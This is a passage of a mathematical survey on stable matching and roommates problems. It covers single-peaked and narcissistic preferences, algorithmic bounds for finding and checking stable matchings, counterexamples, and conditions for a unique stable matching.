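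Bredereck and colleagues assume that the input consists of lists, which don't give ranks directly. But if a program can read any place in a list without scanning it, single-peakedness lets it make the comparison with one look-up. Let the agents be numbered 1 to n along the axis, and let x choose between a on its left and b on its right. The program reads place b − a in x's list, counting x itself as place 1. The first b − a names on the list form an unbroken stretch of the axis that contains x (section 1). This stretch is too short to contain both a and b and too long to fit between them, so it contains exactly one of them, and x prefers that one. The program can tell which one it is because the name at place b − a was the last to join the stretch and must be at one end, and the length of the stretch gives the other end.

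In the six-agent profile, once 3 and 4 have left, agent 2 has to choose between 1 and 5. Their numbers differ by 4, so we check the fourth name on agent 2's list, which is 5. The first four names are therefore agents 2 to 5, so agent 2 prefers 5 to 1.

Even the axis needn't be given. The last name on any list must be at one end of the axis, because all the other names form an unbroken stretch of it. The agent at that end ranks itself first and everybody else in order of distance along the axis, so its list gives the order of the axis. For example, agent 3's list ends with 6, and agent 6's list is 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. This takes n + 1 look-ups.

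Altogether the procedure needs about 3n look-ups, or 3,000 for a thousand agents, compared with 500,000 when agents read down their lists. So Bartholdi and Trick's linear bound does hold for lists, on two conditions. First, the lists must be stored so that any position can be read directly. If agents can only reveal their choices one by one from the top, as in an interview, the shortcut is unavailable. Second, the preferences must be known beforehand to be narcissistic and single-peaked. The procedure leaves almost all entries unread, so if the pattern fails somewhere among them, it may return an unstable matching without any sign of error. Testing for the pattern takes additional work, which section 7 covers.

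### Checking is faster than finding without narcissism

Without narcissism, an agent's favourite can be anywhere on the axis, and the argument about neighbours fails. Künnemann, Moeller and colleagues (2016), in *Subquadratic Algorithms for Succinct Stable Matching*, studied two-sided markets of this kind. The tutors have an axis on which every student's preferences are single-peaked, and the students have one for the tutors' preferences. They proved that checking whether a given matching is stable takes order n log n time, provided that comparisons take constant time. (With known axes and lists that can be opened anywhere, the look-up trick works here too, since it only needs the stretch to contain the agent's favourite.)

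The algorithm uses the fact that the tutors a student prefers to their current partner form an unbroken stretch of the axis, as do the students a tutor prefers to theirs. A binary search finds the ends of each stretch with about log n comparisons. A student and a tutor block the matching exactly when each lies in the other's stretch. To look for such a pair, the algorithm goes through the tutors from left to right and keeps a sorted collection of the students whose stretch includes the current tutor. At each tutor, it checks whether the collection contains a student in that tutor's stretch. Every student enters and leaves the collection at most once, and each operation takes about log n steps.

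They also use a four-by-four market to show why finding a matching is harder. Here is the market, with students 1 to 4 and tutors A to D, and its stable matching.

| Agent | Ranking | Partner | Preferred to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | C, B, D, A | D | B and C |
| Student 2 | C, B, D, A | B | C |
| Student 3 | D, C, B, A | C | D |
| Student 4 | B, A, C, D | A | B |
| Tutor A | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 4 | 2 and 3 |
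| Tutor B | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tutor C | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Tutor D | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 2 |

The matching is stable because it has no blocking pair. No student prefers tutor A to their own partner. Students 1 and 4 would rather have B, but B would switch only for student 3. Students 1 and 2 would rather have C, who would switch only for student 4, and student 3 would rather have D, who would switch only for student 2. This is also the only stable matching, because the Gale-Shapley procedure gives the same result whichever side proposes. Nobody gets their first choice, so no student and tutor rank each other first, and any method that permanently matches someone with their favourite available partner makes a mistake at its first step.

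Künnemann and colleagues show that settling the students one at a time also fails if the program must fix each student's partner before reading the remaining students' lists. This holds even if the program chooses the order and need not give each student their favourite. Suppose tutor A ranks three students 1, 2, 3, while tutors B and C both rank them 2, 1, 3. Student 1 ranks the tutors C, B, A, and students 2 and 3 both rank them A, B, C. The only stable matching gives C to student 1, A to student 2 and B to student 3, so a program that settles student 1 before student 2 must choose C for student 1. If student 2's list then turns out to be C, B, A, student 2 and tutor C will block. Settling student 2 first also fails, because the program must choose A for student 2, and student 1's list might turn out to begin with A, who prefers student 1.

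The Gale-Shapley procedure always finds a stable matching, but it doesn't benefit from the structure. Suppose n students all rank n tutors the same way, and the tutors all rank the students the same way. The stable matching pairs the best student with the best tutor, the second with the second, and so on. These preferences are single-peaked, yet the student ranked k-th still makes k proposals, for a total of n(n + 1)/2.

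The abstract of Künnemann and colleagues' paper lists the single-peaked model among those with faster algorithms for finding a stable matching, but none of the paper's theorems gives one. For single-peaked preferences without narcissism, they give a fast algorithm for checking whether a matching is stable, but none faster than n² for finding one. The two tasks are equally hard with arbitrary preferences, so a proof that finding takes quadratic time would show that single-peaked preferences make checking easier than finding.

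### Shared lists and weighted attributes

Other kinds of structure also make preferences short to describe. In the *d-list model*, the agents on each side use at most d different rankings. For instance, all engineering students might rank the tutors one way and all law students another. In the *d-attribute model*, every agent has d numbers describing it, such as income, height and age, and d weights for how much it values each number in a partner. It ranks partners by the weighted sum. Either way, writing down the whole market takes about dn numbers instead of 2n², so an algorithm no longer needs n² time just to read its input.

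Künnemann and colleagues obtained the following bounds. The exponents in the last two rows leave out logarithmic factors.

| Preferences | Finding a stable matching | Checking one |
|---|---|---|
| d lists on each side | nothing better than n², even for d = 2 | dn |
| d attributes, at most C different values | C^(2d) · n(d + log n) | as for any attributes |
| d attributes on one side, one on the other | n^(2 − 1/⌊d/2⌋), for d ≥ 2 | as for any attributes |
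| d attributes, any values | nothing better than n² | n^(2 − 1/(2d)) |

The check for lists compares the students who use one list with the tutors who use one list. Let s be the student these tutors like best, and t the tutor these students like best. If s prefers their current partner to t, then s also prefers that partner to every other tutor in the group, so s can be set aside. If t prefers their current partner to s, then t can be set aside for the same reason. Otherwise, s and t block the matching. Every step sets someone aside, and each agent appears in at most d of these group comparisons, so the total time is proportional to dn.

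When attributes and weights can take only a few values, the agents on one side fall into a limited number of types. With three yes/no attributes and three yes/no weights, there are at most 64. All tutors of one type look the same to every student and rank the students the same way, so an algorithm can treat each type as a single school with many places. Students then propose to types instead of individual tutors, and each student makes at most 64 proposals.

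Suppose one side has a single attribute, so that students differ only in their test scores, and every tutor prefers higher scores. Then the best student can take a favourite tutor, the second-best can take a favourite among the rest, and so on. The running time comes from finding each student's favourite among the remaining tutors, which geometric search methods can do without checking them all. If only k tutors prefer high scores and the others prefer low scores, the market splits in two, with the k highest-scoring students matched to the first group of tutors and the remaining students to the second. *Euclidean TSP, Motorcycle Graphs, and Other New Applications of Nearest-Neighbor Chains* (2019) improved two of these exponents by balancing the time spent on preparation against the time spent on each search. The time for finding a matching with four attributes on one side and one on the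 other falls from about n^1.5 to about n^1.33, and the time for checking a matching with four attributes on both sides falls from about n^1.88 to n^1.6.

The simplest case in which Künnemann and colleagues could not find a stable matching in less than n² time has two preference lists on each side. With only one list per side, finding the matching is immediate. A market with two lists per side may have a single stable matching in which nobody gets a first choice.

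The 2019 work on nearest-neighbour chains also covers a narcissistic form of the attribute model, in which each agent's weights equal its own attributes, so someone with a high income cares a lot about income. Any two agents p and q then value each other equally, because both values are the sum of the products of their attributes. These are the symmetric utilities of section 2, which guarantee that some pair are each other's favourites. A search can find such a pair quickly by starting with any agent, moving to its favourite on the other side, then to that agent's favourite, and so on. The value of the pairing goes up at every step, so the chain can't loop, and it ends when two agents are each other's favourites. After matching them, the search continues from the previous agent in the chain, which keeps the total number of steps proportional to n.

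Each step needs a search for one agent's favourite among those who remain. With two attributes, a search takes about log n time and the whole algorithm n log n. With three the total is about n^1.33, and with k attributes, for k of four or more, it is about n^(2 − 4/(k + 2)). For ten attributes this is already n^1.67, and it gets closer to n² as k increases. (Section 8 covers agents who are points in space and rank each other by distance.)

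### Why many attributes bring the quadratic time back

If the *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* is true, the savings have to shrink as the number of attributes grows. The hypothesis is about the k-SAT problem. The input is a formula over N true/false variables, made up of clauses that each list at most k conditions, such as "variable 3 is false". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies at least one condition in every clause. Trying every assignment takes about 2^N steps. Faster methods exist for each fixed k, but the known savings get smaller as k increases. The hypothesis is that this is unavoidable, meaning that for every ε > 0, there is a k for which k-SAT takes at least about 2^((1 − ε)N) steps.

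Künnemann and colleagues connect this with stable matching through a series of translations.

1. Split the N variables into two halves. Each half has n = 2^(N/2) possible assignments. For each of them, write a string of zeros and ones with one position per clause, putting a 1 wherever the assignment fails to satisfy the clause on its own.
2. Two half-assignments together satisfy the whole formula exactly when no position has a 1 in both strings. So the question becomes whether one string from each half have no 1 in common. Finding out in n^(2 − ε) time would solve the original problem in 2^((1 − ε/2)N) steps, which the hypothesis forbids.
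3. Flip every digit in the second half's strings. A string with i ones then has no 1 in common with an original string exactly when it shares all i of its ones with the flipped version. Grouping the first half's strings by their number of ones turns the question into whether a pair from the two collections has at least i ones in common.
4. Make a student out of every string in one collection and a tutor out of every string in the other, with the string serving as both attributes and weights. The value of a student and a tutor to each other is the number of ones they share.

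If some student and tutor have a value of at least i, every stable matching includes a pair with a value of at least i, because otherwise those two would block it. So checking the n pairs of any stable matching is enough to answer the question about the strings. If a stable matching could be found in n^(2 − ε) time for any number of attributes, k-SAT would be easier than the hypothesis allows.

The number of attributes here is the number of clauses. A known technique reduces the formula to ones with at most a constant times N clauses, where N is 2 log n, so the hardness begins around log n attributes. If d grows faster than log n, no algorithm can take n^(2 − ε) time for any fixed ε, assuming the hypothesis. Künnemann and colleagues prove the same for checking a matching, even when every attribute and weight is 0 or 1. When d is only a constant multiple of log n and the attributes and weights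 are all 0 or 1, their randomised check takes less than n² time, by a margin that disappears as the constant grows.

The agents in this construction are narcissistic, since their weights equal their attributes. Ties aside, every group that includes both students and tutors has a mutual top pair, as with narcissistic single-peaked preferences. Mutual top pairs are therefore not enough for a fast algorithm. On an axis, an agent can find its favourite by comparing only two neighbours, but with many attributes this can take almost as long as looking at everybody.

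## What happens in the roommates problem when agents do not rank themselves first?

When preferences are narcissistic and single-peaked, everyone's favourite is a neighbour on the axis, and the proof in section 2 depends on this. If agents can rank somebody else first, a favourite can be anywhere on the axis, and there may be no mutual top pair for the proof to start from. The theorem fails too, and four agents are enough for a counterexample.

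Suppose four people are looking for flatmates. On a scale of tidiness, agent 4 scores 0, agent 1 scores 4, agent 3 scores 5 and agent 2 scores 7. Agent 3 wants someone as tidy as itself, and the others (even agent 4) want someone as tidy as agent 2. Everyone ranks people by how close their scores are to this ideal:

- agent 1: 2, 3, 1, 4
- agent 2: 2, 3, 1, 4
- agent 3: 3, 1, 2, 4
- agent 4: 2, 3, 1, 4

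This profile is single-peaked on the axis 4, 1, 3, 2, because the top k agents in each ranking are consecutive on the axis for every k. For agent 1, these sets are {2}, {3, 2}, {1, 3, 2} and then all four agents. For agent 3, they are {3}, {1, 3}, {1, 3, 2} and then all four. The profile is also single-crossing, because it has only two distinct rankings and we can put agent 3 at one end of the line. It is even one-dimensional Euclidean. The only restriction from section 1 that it lacks is narcissism.

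If everyone has to share, an agent's own name has no effect, and deleting it leaves these lists:

- agent 1: 2, 3, 4
- agent 2: 3, 1, 4
- agent 3: 1, 2, 4
- agent 4: 2, 3, 1

The first three lists come from the example in section 1 that has no stable matching. As in that example, each of the three ways to pair up the four people fails because whoever lives with agent 4 forms a blocking pair with one of the other two.

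Agents 1 and 2 started with identical rankings. They disagree now only because agent 2 can't be its own roommate and has to turn to agent 3.

A stable matching can fail to exist even if only one agent isn't narcissistic. The argument doesn't use agent 4's list, so we can change it to 4, 1, 3, 2, which means agent 4 wants someone as untidy as itself. The profile is still single-peaked on the same axis, and it is single-crossing in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Now only agent 1 ranks somebody else first, and there is still no stable matching.

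### Letting agents stay single

Suppose the four people can also live alone. In Bade's reading of their lists (section 2), an agent would rather be alone than with anyone listed below its own name. The partners listed above its own name are *acceptable*. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody would rather be alone than with their partner. The number of agents no longer has to be even.

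This freedom doesn't guarantee a stable matching. Herings and Zhou (2026), in *Semi-stability in Roommate Problems*, give an example with three agents:

- agent 1: 2, 3, 1
- agent 2: 3, 1, 2
- agent 3: 1, 2, 3

No matching of the three agents is stable. If all three are single, any two would rather pair up. If two are paired, one of them prefers the third, who would rather have any partner than be alone. The profile isn't single-peaked, because each agent ranks itself last, and single-peaked preferences over three alternatives never have all three ranked last by someone.

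Herings and Zhou respond by weakening stability. They forbid some pairs from forming, and require that no smaller part of the ban would be enough to produce a stable outcome. They prove that such an outcome always exists and that, if there are no ties, nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the flat example with compulsory sharing, forbidding 2 and 3 from living together is enough. Then 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 is stable, since agent 1 has its first choice and agent 2 would leave only for agent 3.

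### Two groups on one axis

We can also keep the definition of stability and restrict the preferences. When agents may stay single, single-peakedness alone guarantees a stable matching, provided that each agent includes itself in its preference list and has a place on the axis like any other. Chung proved this first, and Bade later gave a proof that turns the roommates problem into a two-sided market.

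Bade's example is a scale of students from quiet bookworms to party animals. A shy student might want a livelier roommate to improve their social life, and a sociable one might hope to pick up a studious roommate's habits. For the proof, an agent is *right-looking* if its favourite lies to its right on the axis, and *left-looking* otherwise, including when it ranks itself first.

1. No two right-looking agents accept each other. Suppose x is to the left of y and both are right-looking. Agent y's favourite is to the right of y, so going from that favourite to x we pass y itself. Since y's liking falls steadily along the way, y prefers being alone to being with x.
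2. No two left-looking agents accept each other either. If x is to the left of y, then x's favourite is x itself or someone further left. Agent y is further from this favourite than x is, so x prefers being alone to being with y.
3. In a stable matching nobody would rather be alone, so every pair consists of one right-looking and one left-looking agent.
4. Two agents from the same group can never block such a matching. One of them would rather be alone than with the other, and it already has something at least as good as being alone.
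5. So the stable matchings of the roommates problem are exactly those of the two-sided market between the two groups. Gale and Shapley proved that such a market always has one.

The Gale-Shapley procedure needs only small changes when agents may stay single. Proposers stop when they reach their own names on their preference lists, and everyone rejects proposals from agents they rank below themselves. The two groups can have different sizes.

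In the flat example, the axis is 4, 1, 3, 2. Agents 4 and 1 are right-looking, while agents 3 and 2 rank themselves first and so are left-looking. If agents 4 and 1 propose, 2 and 3 refuse both, since they would rather live alone. Agent 4 would also be happy with agent 1, but 1 prefers being alone. The only stable matching leaves all four single.

Here is an example with more activity. Six students, numbered from the quietest to the liveliest, have these single-peaked preferences:

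| Agent | Ranking | Acceptable partners | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1, 5, 6 | 3, 2, 4 | right |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 2, 1, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | right |
| 3 | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 1 | left |
| 4 | 3, 2, 4, 5, 1, 6 | 3, 2 | left |
| 5 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 6 | right |
| 6 | 4, 5, 3, 6, 2, 1 | 4, 5, 3 | left |

Suppose the right-looking agents propose. Agents 1 and 2 both propose to 3, who keeps 2, and agent 5 proposes to 6, who accepts. Agent 1's second choice is agent 2, but 2 is also right-looking and would rather live alone than with 1. Agent 1 then proposes to 4, who refuses for the same reason, and agent 1 prefers living alone to its remaining options. So 2 lives with 3, 5 lives with 6, and 1 and 4 live alone. Agent 6 would rather live with 4 than with 5, but 4 prefers living alone to living with 6.

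Putting each agent's own name on the axis is a strong assumption because it means nobody accepts partners on both sides of themselves. For example, a student who wants a slightly livelier roommate must prefer living alone to sharing with someone slightly quieter. An agent who would accept anybody ranks itself last, and the last name on a single-peaked list is at one end of the axis, so at most two agents can accept everybody. If living alone is expensive, most people would probably accept partners in both directions, and Bade's result wouldn't apply to them. Section 2's theorem wouldn't necessarily apply either, since it requires everyone to want a partner like themselves.

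### Several stable matchings

Bade's result guarantees that a stable matching exists but not that it is unique. Bade gives a profile, single-peaked on the axis 1, 2, 3, 4, with two:

- agent 1: 4, 3, 2, 1
- agent 2: 3, 4, 2, 1
- agent 3: 1, 2, 3, 4
- agent 4: 2, 1, 3, 4

Agents 1 and 2 are right-looking, and 3 and 4 are left-looking. Pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 gives the right-looking agents their first choices and the left-looking agents their second choices. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 does the opposite. In both matchings the paired agents look towards each other, but the right-looking agents prefer the first matching and the left-looking agents prefer the second.

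The number of stable matchings can grow very quickly. Suppose we put ten copies of this group side by side on a longer axis, and each agent ranks the members of other groups below itself. Each group can independently have either of its two stable matchings, so these 40 agents have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 stable matchings.

These stable matchings form a *distributive lattice*. Roommates problems in general lack this structure, as Klaus (2013) notes in *Consistency and its Converse for Roommate Markets*. To see how two stable matchings combine, take two copies of the group, and suppose one stable matching gives the right-looking agents their first choices only in the first copy, while another does so only in the second. If every right-looking agent takes the better of its two partners, all four get their first choices, and the result is again a stable matching. The same holds if the left-looking agents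 choose, and for any two stable matchings in a two-sided market. Donald Knuth credited the lattice result to John Conway.

When the right-looking agents propose, the Gale-Shapley procedure finds the stable matching that is best for all of them and worst for every left-looking agent. This conflict gives agents a reason to misreport their preferences, which is Bade's main subject (section 9).

### Odd rings

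Chung's earlier proof, in *On the existence of stable roommate matchings*, used the condition from section 2 that no ring has an odd number of members. A ring is a circle of agents who each prefer the next member to the previous one. When agents may stay single, each member must also prefer the previous one to being alone. If sharing is compulsory, agents 1, 2 and 3 in the flat example form an odd ring.

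Bade's division of agents into right-looking and left-looking leads to a short proof that single-peaked preferences have no odd rings when agents may stay single. Any two neighbours in a ring accept each other, so one must be right-looking and the other left-looking. The two types alternate around the ring, so it has an even number of members. In Bade's profile, agents 1, 4, 2 and 3 form a ring in that order, and each ranks the next agent first and the previous one second.

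Tan explained in 1991 why it matters whether the number is odd, using what he called a *stable partition*. It arranges all the agents in circles, where a circle can also be a pair or a single agent. In a circle of three or more, everyone prefers the agent ahead to the agent behind. No two agents, in the same circle or not, prefer each other to the agents behind them. In a pair, the partner is both ahead and behind, and a single agent counts as being behind itself. Every roommates problem has a stable partition.

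If a circle has an even number of members, we can split it into pairs of neighbours, and everyone gets a partner at least as good as the one behind them. If we can do this for every circle, the result is a stable matching. But an odd circle of three or more always has somebody left over. Tan called an odd circle an *odd party*, and proved that a stable matching in which everyone has a partner exists if and only if there is no odd party. In the flat example, the stable partition consists of the circle 1, 2, 3 and agent 4 alone.

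An odd ring does no harm if its members have better options elsewhere. Diamantoudi, Miyagawa and Xue (2002), in *Random Paths to Stability in the Roommate Problem*, repeat an example of Chung's, in which these are the acceptable partners:

- agent 1: 2
- agent 2: 1, 3, 4
- agent 3: 4, 2
- agent 4: 2, 3

Agents 2, 3 and 4 form an odd ring, but 1 and 2 are each other's first choice. Once they are together, 3 and 4 are happy to pair up, and the matching is stable. So Chung's condition is sufficient but not necessary. (Bade's paper calls it necessary, apparently by mistake.)

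Section 2's theorem doesn't follow from Chung's condition. Suppose that everyone has to share, and that five of the agents have these narcissistic preferences, single-peaked on the axis 1 to 5:

- agent 1: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
- agent 2: 2, 3, 1, 4, 5
- agent 3: 3, 4, 5, 2, 1
- agent 4: 4, 3, 2, 1, 5
- agent 5: 5, 4, 3, 2, 1

In the cyclic order 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, with 1 following 4, each agent prefers the next one to the previous one, so the five agents form an odd ring. If we add a sixth agent at the right-hand end whom all the others rank last, Bartholdi and Trick's theorem still guarantees exactly one stable matching, which pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. The ring does not prevent a stable matching because 3 and 4 are each other's first choice.

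### Reaching stability by chance

Chung also proved that if there are no odd rings, the random process from section 2, in which blocking pairs form one after another, reaches a stable matching with probability one. Single-peaked preferences therefore also guarantee this convergence if agents are allowed to stay single.

In Bade's four-agent profile, the process can cycle for a while. Suppose that 1 and 4 are matched and 2 and 3 are single. Agent 4 leaves for 2, then 2 for 3, 3 for 1, and 1 for 4, which restores the original matching. But at every step, the only other blocking pair is the two single agents, and the matching becomes stable if they pair up. If the two blocking pairs are equally likely to form each time, the chance that the agents are still cycling after ten moves is 1 in 1,024. If all four start single, the two stable matchings are equally likely.

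Diamantoudi and colleagues considered the same kind of random process and proved that odd rings don't prevent it from reaching a stable matching, as long as one exists and preferences have no ties. Their proof shows that, from any unstable matching, some sequence of blocking pairs leads to a matching that has more in common with a given stable matching.

1. If two partners in S form a blocking pair for M, let them get together.
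2. Otherwise, let everyone whose partner differs between the two matchings point to the better of their two partners. The pointers form closed circles with an even number of members. Those who prefer S alternate with those who prefer M.
3. Take any blocking pair. At least one of its members, x, prefers S to M, because otherwise the two would block S as well. When x leaves, its partner y is left alone.
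4. Agent y's partner in S, z, was pointing to y, so z prefers y to its current partner. Agent y would rather have z than nobody, so they are now a blocking pair. When they get together, M has gained a pair from S.

The details vary when x leaves with z, or with someone who had the same partner in both matchings, but a few more moves still produce a gain. Repeating these steps leads to a stable matching, though not necessarily S, so the random process reaches stability with probability one here too.

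The result fails if ties are allowed. In Chung's example with the odd ring 2, 3, 4, suppose that agent 1 is indifferent between being with 2 and being alone. The only stable matching is still 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. But if agent 1 starts alone, it never has a reason to move, and the other three keep leaving one another for new partners forever.

### Comparing the conditions

Gudmundsson's review compares conditions that guarantee a stable roommates matching. One is the symmetric utilities from section 2, where the two members of each possible pair agree on how good their pairing is. *Representing Roommates' Preferences with Symmetric Utilities* (Rodrigues Neto, 2006) proved that, without ties, preferences can have this form if and only if they contain no rings, odd or even. This includes rings whose members would rather be alone than with the agent behind them.

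If the pairs can be numbered in this way, there are no rings, by the argument from section 2 about the temperature profile, because the numbers would have to increase all the way round a ring. Conversely, suppose there are no rings. We say that one pair is below another if they share a member who prefers the second. Following these comparisons upwards never leads back to the same pair, so we can put all the pairs in a single order that respects every comparison and use each pair's position as its number.

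Rodrigues Neto gives the example of salespeople who work in pairs and split their commission equally. There are also no rings when everyone ranks the others in the same order. In the flat example with compulsory sharing, agents 1, 2 and 4 agree on the order 2, 3, 1, 4. If agent 3 adopted this order too, 2 and 3 would choose each other, 1 would be left with 4, and the matching would be stable.

Ruling out every ring also makes the stable matching unique. If there were two stable matchings, letting everyone point to the better of their two partners would produce an even ring, as in Diamantoudi and colleagues' proof. The conditions compare as follows when there are no ties:

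| Condition | Is there always a stable matching? | Is it always unique? | Does the condition survive when agents leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rings (symmetric utilities) | yes | yes | yes |
| Narcissistic and single-peaked, everyone must share | yes, if the number of agents is even | yes | yes |
| Single-peaked, agents may stay single | yes | no | yes |
| No odd rings | yes | no | yes |
| No odd party, everyone must share | yes | no | no |

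A group with no rings has no odd rings. Klaus points out that two-sided markets also have no odd rings, and that if a group has no odd rings, neither does any part of it. The last row is different because a group can have a stable matching even when part of it does not. For example, the six agents near the end of section 2 have a stable matching, but four of them on their own do not.

Single-peakedness with the option of staying single neither implies symmetric utilities nor follows from them. Bade's four-agent profile is single-peaked but has an even ring, so it can't have symmetric utilities. The people in section 2 who live in three villages and a town have symmetric utilities because they rank each other by distance, but their preferences aren't single-peaked on any axis.

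## When does a two-sided market have only one stable matching?

Every two-sided market has a stable matching, so restrictions on preferences matter here only for uniqueness. Real markets seem to have several stable matchings less often than one might expect. Gutin and colleagues point to studies that found a unique or nearly unique stable matching in the programme assigning new American doctors to hospitals, in Boston's school admissions, in online dating and in the Indian marriage market.

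### Structure on both sides is not enough

One might hope that a market has only one stable matching if the preferences on both sides are single-peaked and single-crossing. Four students and four tutors are enough to show that this is false:

| Student | Ranking | Tutor | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| 2 | B, A, C, D | B | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | C, D, B, A | C | 4, 3, 1, 2 |
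| 4 | D, C, B, A | D | 3, 4, 1, 2 |

The students' preferences are single-peaked on the axis A, B, C, D. Student 3, for instance, ranks C first, then D, then B, so this student's top choices always form an unbroken stretch of the axis. The tutors' preferences are single-peaked on the axis 2, 1, 4, 3, where tutor B ranks 1 first, then 2, then 4. Both sides' preferences are also single-crossing. In the student order 1, 2, 3, 4, the preference between A and B switches between students 1 and 2, the one between C and D switches between students 3 and 4, and the other four switch between students 2 and 3. In the tutor order A, B, C, D, the preference between 1 and 2 switches between tutors A and B, the one between 3 and 4 switches between tutors C and D, and the rest switch between tutors B and C.

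Students 1 and 2 rank tutors A and B above the other two, and A and B rank students 1 and 2 above the other two. Every stable matching therefore pairs these four among themselves. If student 1 or 2 were with C or D, then A or B would be with 3 or 4, and that student and that tutor would prefer each other to their partners. This leaves students 3 and 4 to be matched with C and D. Within the first group, the pairs 1A and 2B give both students their first choices, while 1B and 2A give both tutors theirs, and neither arrangement has a blocking pair. The second group can likewise be matched as 3C and 4D or as 3D and 4C. Either arrangement of the first group can be combined with either arrangement of the second, so the market has four stable matchings.

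These rankings could easily arise if students choose tutors by pace and tutors choose students by lesson time. Suppose the tutors cover 10, 11, 20 and 21 pages an hour, and students 1 to 4 want those speeds, in that order. The tutors like to start at 8, 9, 18 and 19 o'clock, and the students who like those hours best are 2, 1, 4 and 3, respectively. If everyone prefers partners closer to their own ideal, the result is the table above. Both sides' preferences are therefore one-dimensional Euclidean, the most demanding restriction in section 1, but the two sides use different scales, and the students are in a different order on each.

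As with the copies of Bade's group in section 4, we can add more groups of two students and two tutors to both scales, placing each one much further along than the last so that no distances tie. A market with n agents on each side then has 2^(n/2) stable matchings. With 40 students and 40 tutors, that is more than a million.

Knuth asked in 1976 how many stable matchings a market can have if preferences are unrestricted. The best upper bound so far is in *A Sub-3^n Upper Bound on the Number of Stable Matchings*, where Kawarabayashi, Wada and Yoneda (2026) prove that the number is always below 2.999^n. Palmer and Pálvölgyi's earlier bound was about 3.55^n, but Kawarabayashi and colleagues found a numerical error in the last step of its proof, and correcting it raises the bound to 4.01^n. Some markets have about 2.28^n stable matchings, up to a polynomial factor, which grows faster than 2^(n/2),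 or about 1.41^n. With four agents on each side, the maximum is ten of the 24 possible matchings, so the example above is well short of the worst case. The maximum is 16 for five agents on each side, 48 for six and 85 for seven. Random rankings produce far fewer than the maximum on average. Boris Pittel showed in 1989 that the average is about (n ln n)/e, or roughly 2,500 when each side has a thousand agents.

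### Eeckhout's condition

In the four-by-four market no student and tutor are each other's first choice, so the argument from section 2, which builds the matching out of mutual top pairs, has nowhere to start. Eeckhout (2000), in *On the uniqueness of stable marriage matchings*, gave a condition that guarantees such a pair at every step. It requires that we can number the students and the tutors from 1 to n so that, for every i,

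- student i prefers tutor i to tutors i + 1, …, n, and
- tutor i prefers student i to students i + 1, …, n.

Clark later named this the *sequential preference condition*. Student 1 and tutor 1 are a mutual top pair, student 2 and tutor 2 are a mutual top pair among those who remain, and so on. The only stable matching therefore pairs agents with the same number. The market of Ana, Ben and Cal in section 1 satisfies the condition if we number the couples in the order Ben and Xia, Ana and Zoe, Cal and Yusuf.

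Eeckhout's condition requires a mutual top pair only in the full market and in each group that remains as these pairs are removed one by one, so it is weaker than α-reducibility, which requires such a pair in every subgroup.

With two agents on each side, Eeckhout's condition is also necessary. There are 16 possible profiles, 14 of which have a single stable matching, and all 14 satisfy the condition. Eeckhout's abstract says that the condition is necessary in small markets, but three agents on each side are already too many. Gokhale, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *A Gale-Shapley View of Unique Stable Marriages*, give this counterexample:

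- student 1: B, A, C
- student 2: A, B, C
- student 3: A, B, C
- tutor A: 1, 2, 3
- tutor B: 2, 3, 1
- tutor C: 3, 2, 1

Again there is no mutual top pair. When the students propose, tutor B holds student 1, and A keeps 2 and rejects 3. Student 3 then proposes to B and displaces 1. Student 1 proposes to A and displaces 2, who proposes to B and displaces 3. Student 3 ends up with C. The final matching is 1A, 2B, 3C, which gives every tutor their first choice. Student proposals always produce the worst stable matching for the tutors, so there is no other stable matching.

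That run took seven proposals, the most that three students can make. In a market with n agents on each side, the procedure stops as soon as the last tutor gets a proposal, so that tutor gets only one. The others can get at most n each, so the maximum is n² − n + 1. Gokhale and colleagues prove that the stable matching is unique whenever the students' proposals reach this maximum. In that case, n − 1 tutors have received a proposal from every student and are matched with their favourites. No stable matching is worse for these tutors than this one, so they have the same partners in every stable matching, which leaves only one possible partner for the last tutor.

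When n is three or more, markets that require the maximum number of proposals never satisfy Eeckhout's condition. The condition implies a mutual top pair, and the student in that pair proposes only once, whereas reaching the maximum requires every student to propose at least n − 1 times. So a market can have a unique stable matching because pairs agree immediately or because students keep displacing one another for as long as possible.

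*A Note on the Uniqueness of Stable Marriage Matching* (Drgas-Burchardt, 2013) extends a four-by-four example by Alkan to a family of markets in which one stable matching gives everybody their second choice. This is the only stable matching when the number of agents on each side is even, and there is exactly one other when it is odd.

### One pair of lines for both sides

Clark's *no-crossing condition* is stricter than Eeckhout's, but it is easier to connect with the restrictions in section 1. It requires that the students can stand in one line and the tutors in another so that

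- if a student prefers the further back of two tutors, so does every student behind them, and
- if a tutor prefers the further back of two students, so does every tutor behind them.

Each half is single-crossing with a direction added. From the front of the line of students to the back, the preference between two tutors may switch only from the tutor nearer the front to the one nearer the back. The name comes from the fact that if two students each point at whichever of two tutors they prefer, their arrows don't cross.

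The condition implies that there is a mutual top pair:

1. As we walk back along the line of students, their favourite tutors never move forward. If someone's favourite were further forward than the favourite of a student ahead of them, that student would prefer the tutor further back and they themselves wouldn't, which the condition forbids.
2. For the same reason, the tutors' favourite students never move forward as we walk back along the line of tutors.
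3. Start with the student at the front, go to that student's favourite tutor, then to that tutor's favourite student, and continue. The second student on this route can't be ahead of the first, because nobody is. By steps 1 and 2, the third can't be ahead of the second, and so on.
4. The line is finite, so eventually the same student comes up twice in a row. That student and the tutor visited in between are each other's first choice.

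Clark's condition still holds when agents leave, so every subgroup containing both students and tutors has a mutual top pair. The condition therefore implies α-reducibility, which implies Eeckhout's condition.

In the four-by-four market, the route from student 1 goes to A, then to student 2, then to B, and back to student 1. The market violates both Clark's condition and Eeckhout's, although each side satisfies its own half. The students' preferences fit only the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and A, B, C, D, or both reversed. With the tutors in the order A, B, C, D, the tutors' preferences fit only if the students are ordered 2, 1, 4, 3. In the lessons example, the first order of students is by pace and the second is by time of day. If the tutors also chose by pace, the same pair of orders would fit both sides, and 1A, 2B, 3C, 4D would be the only stable matching.

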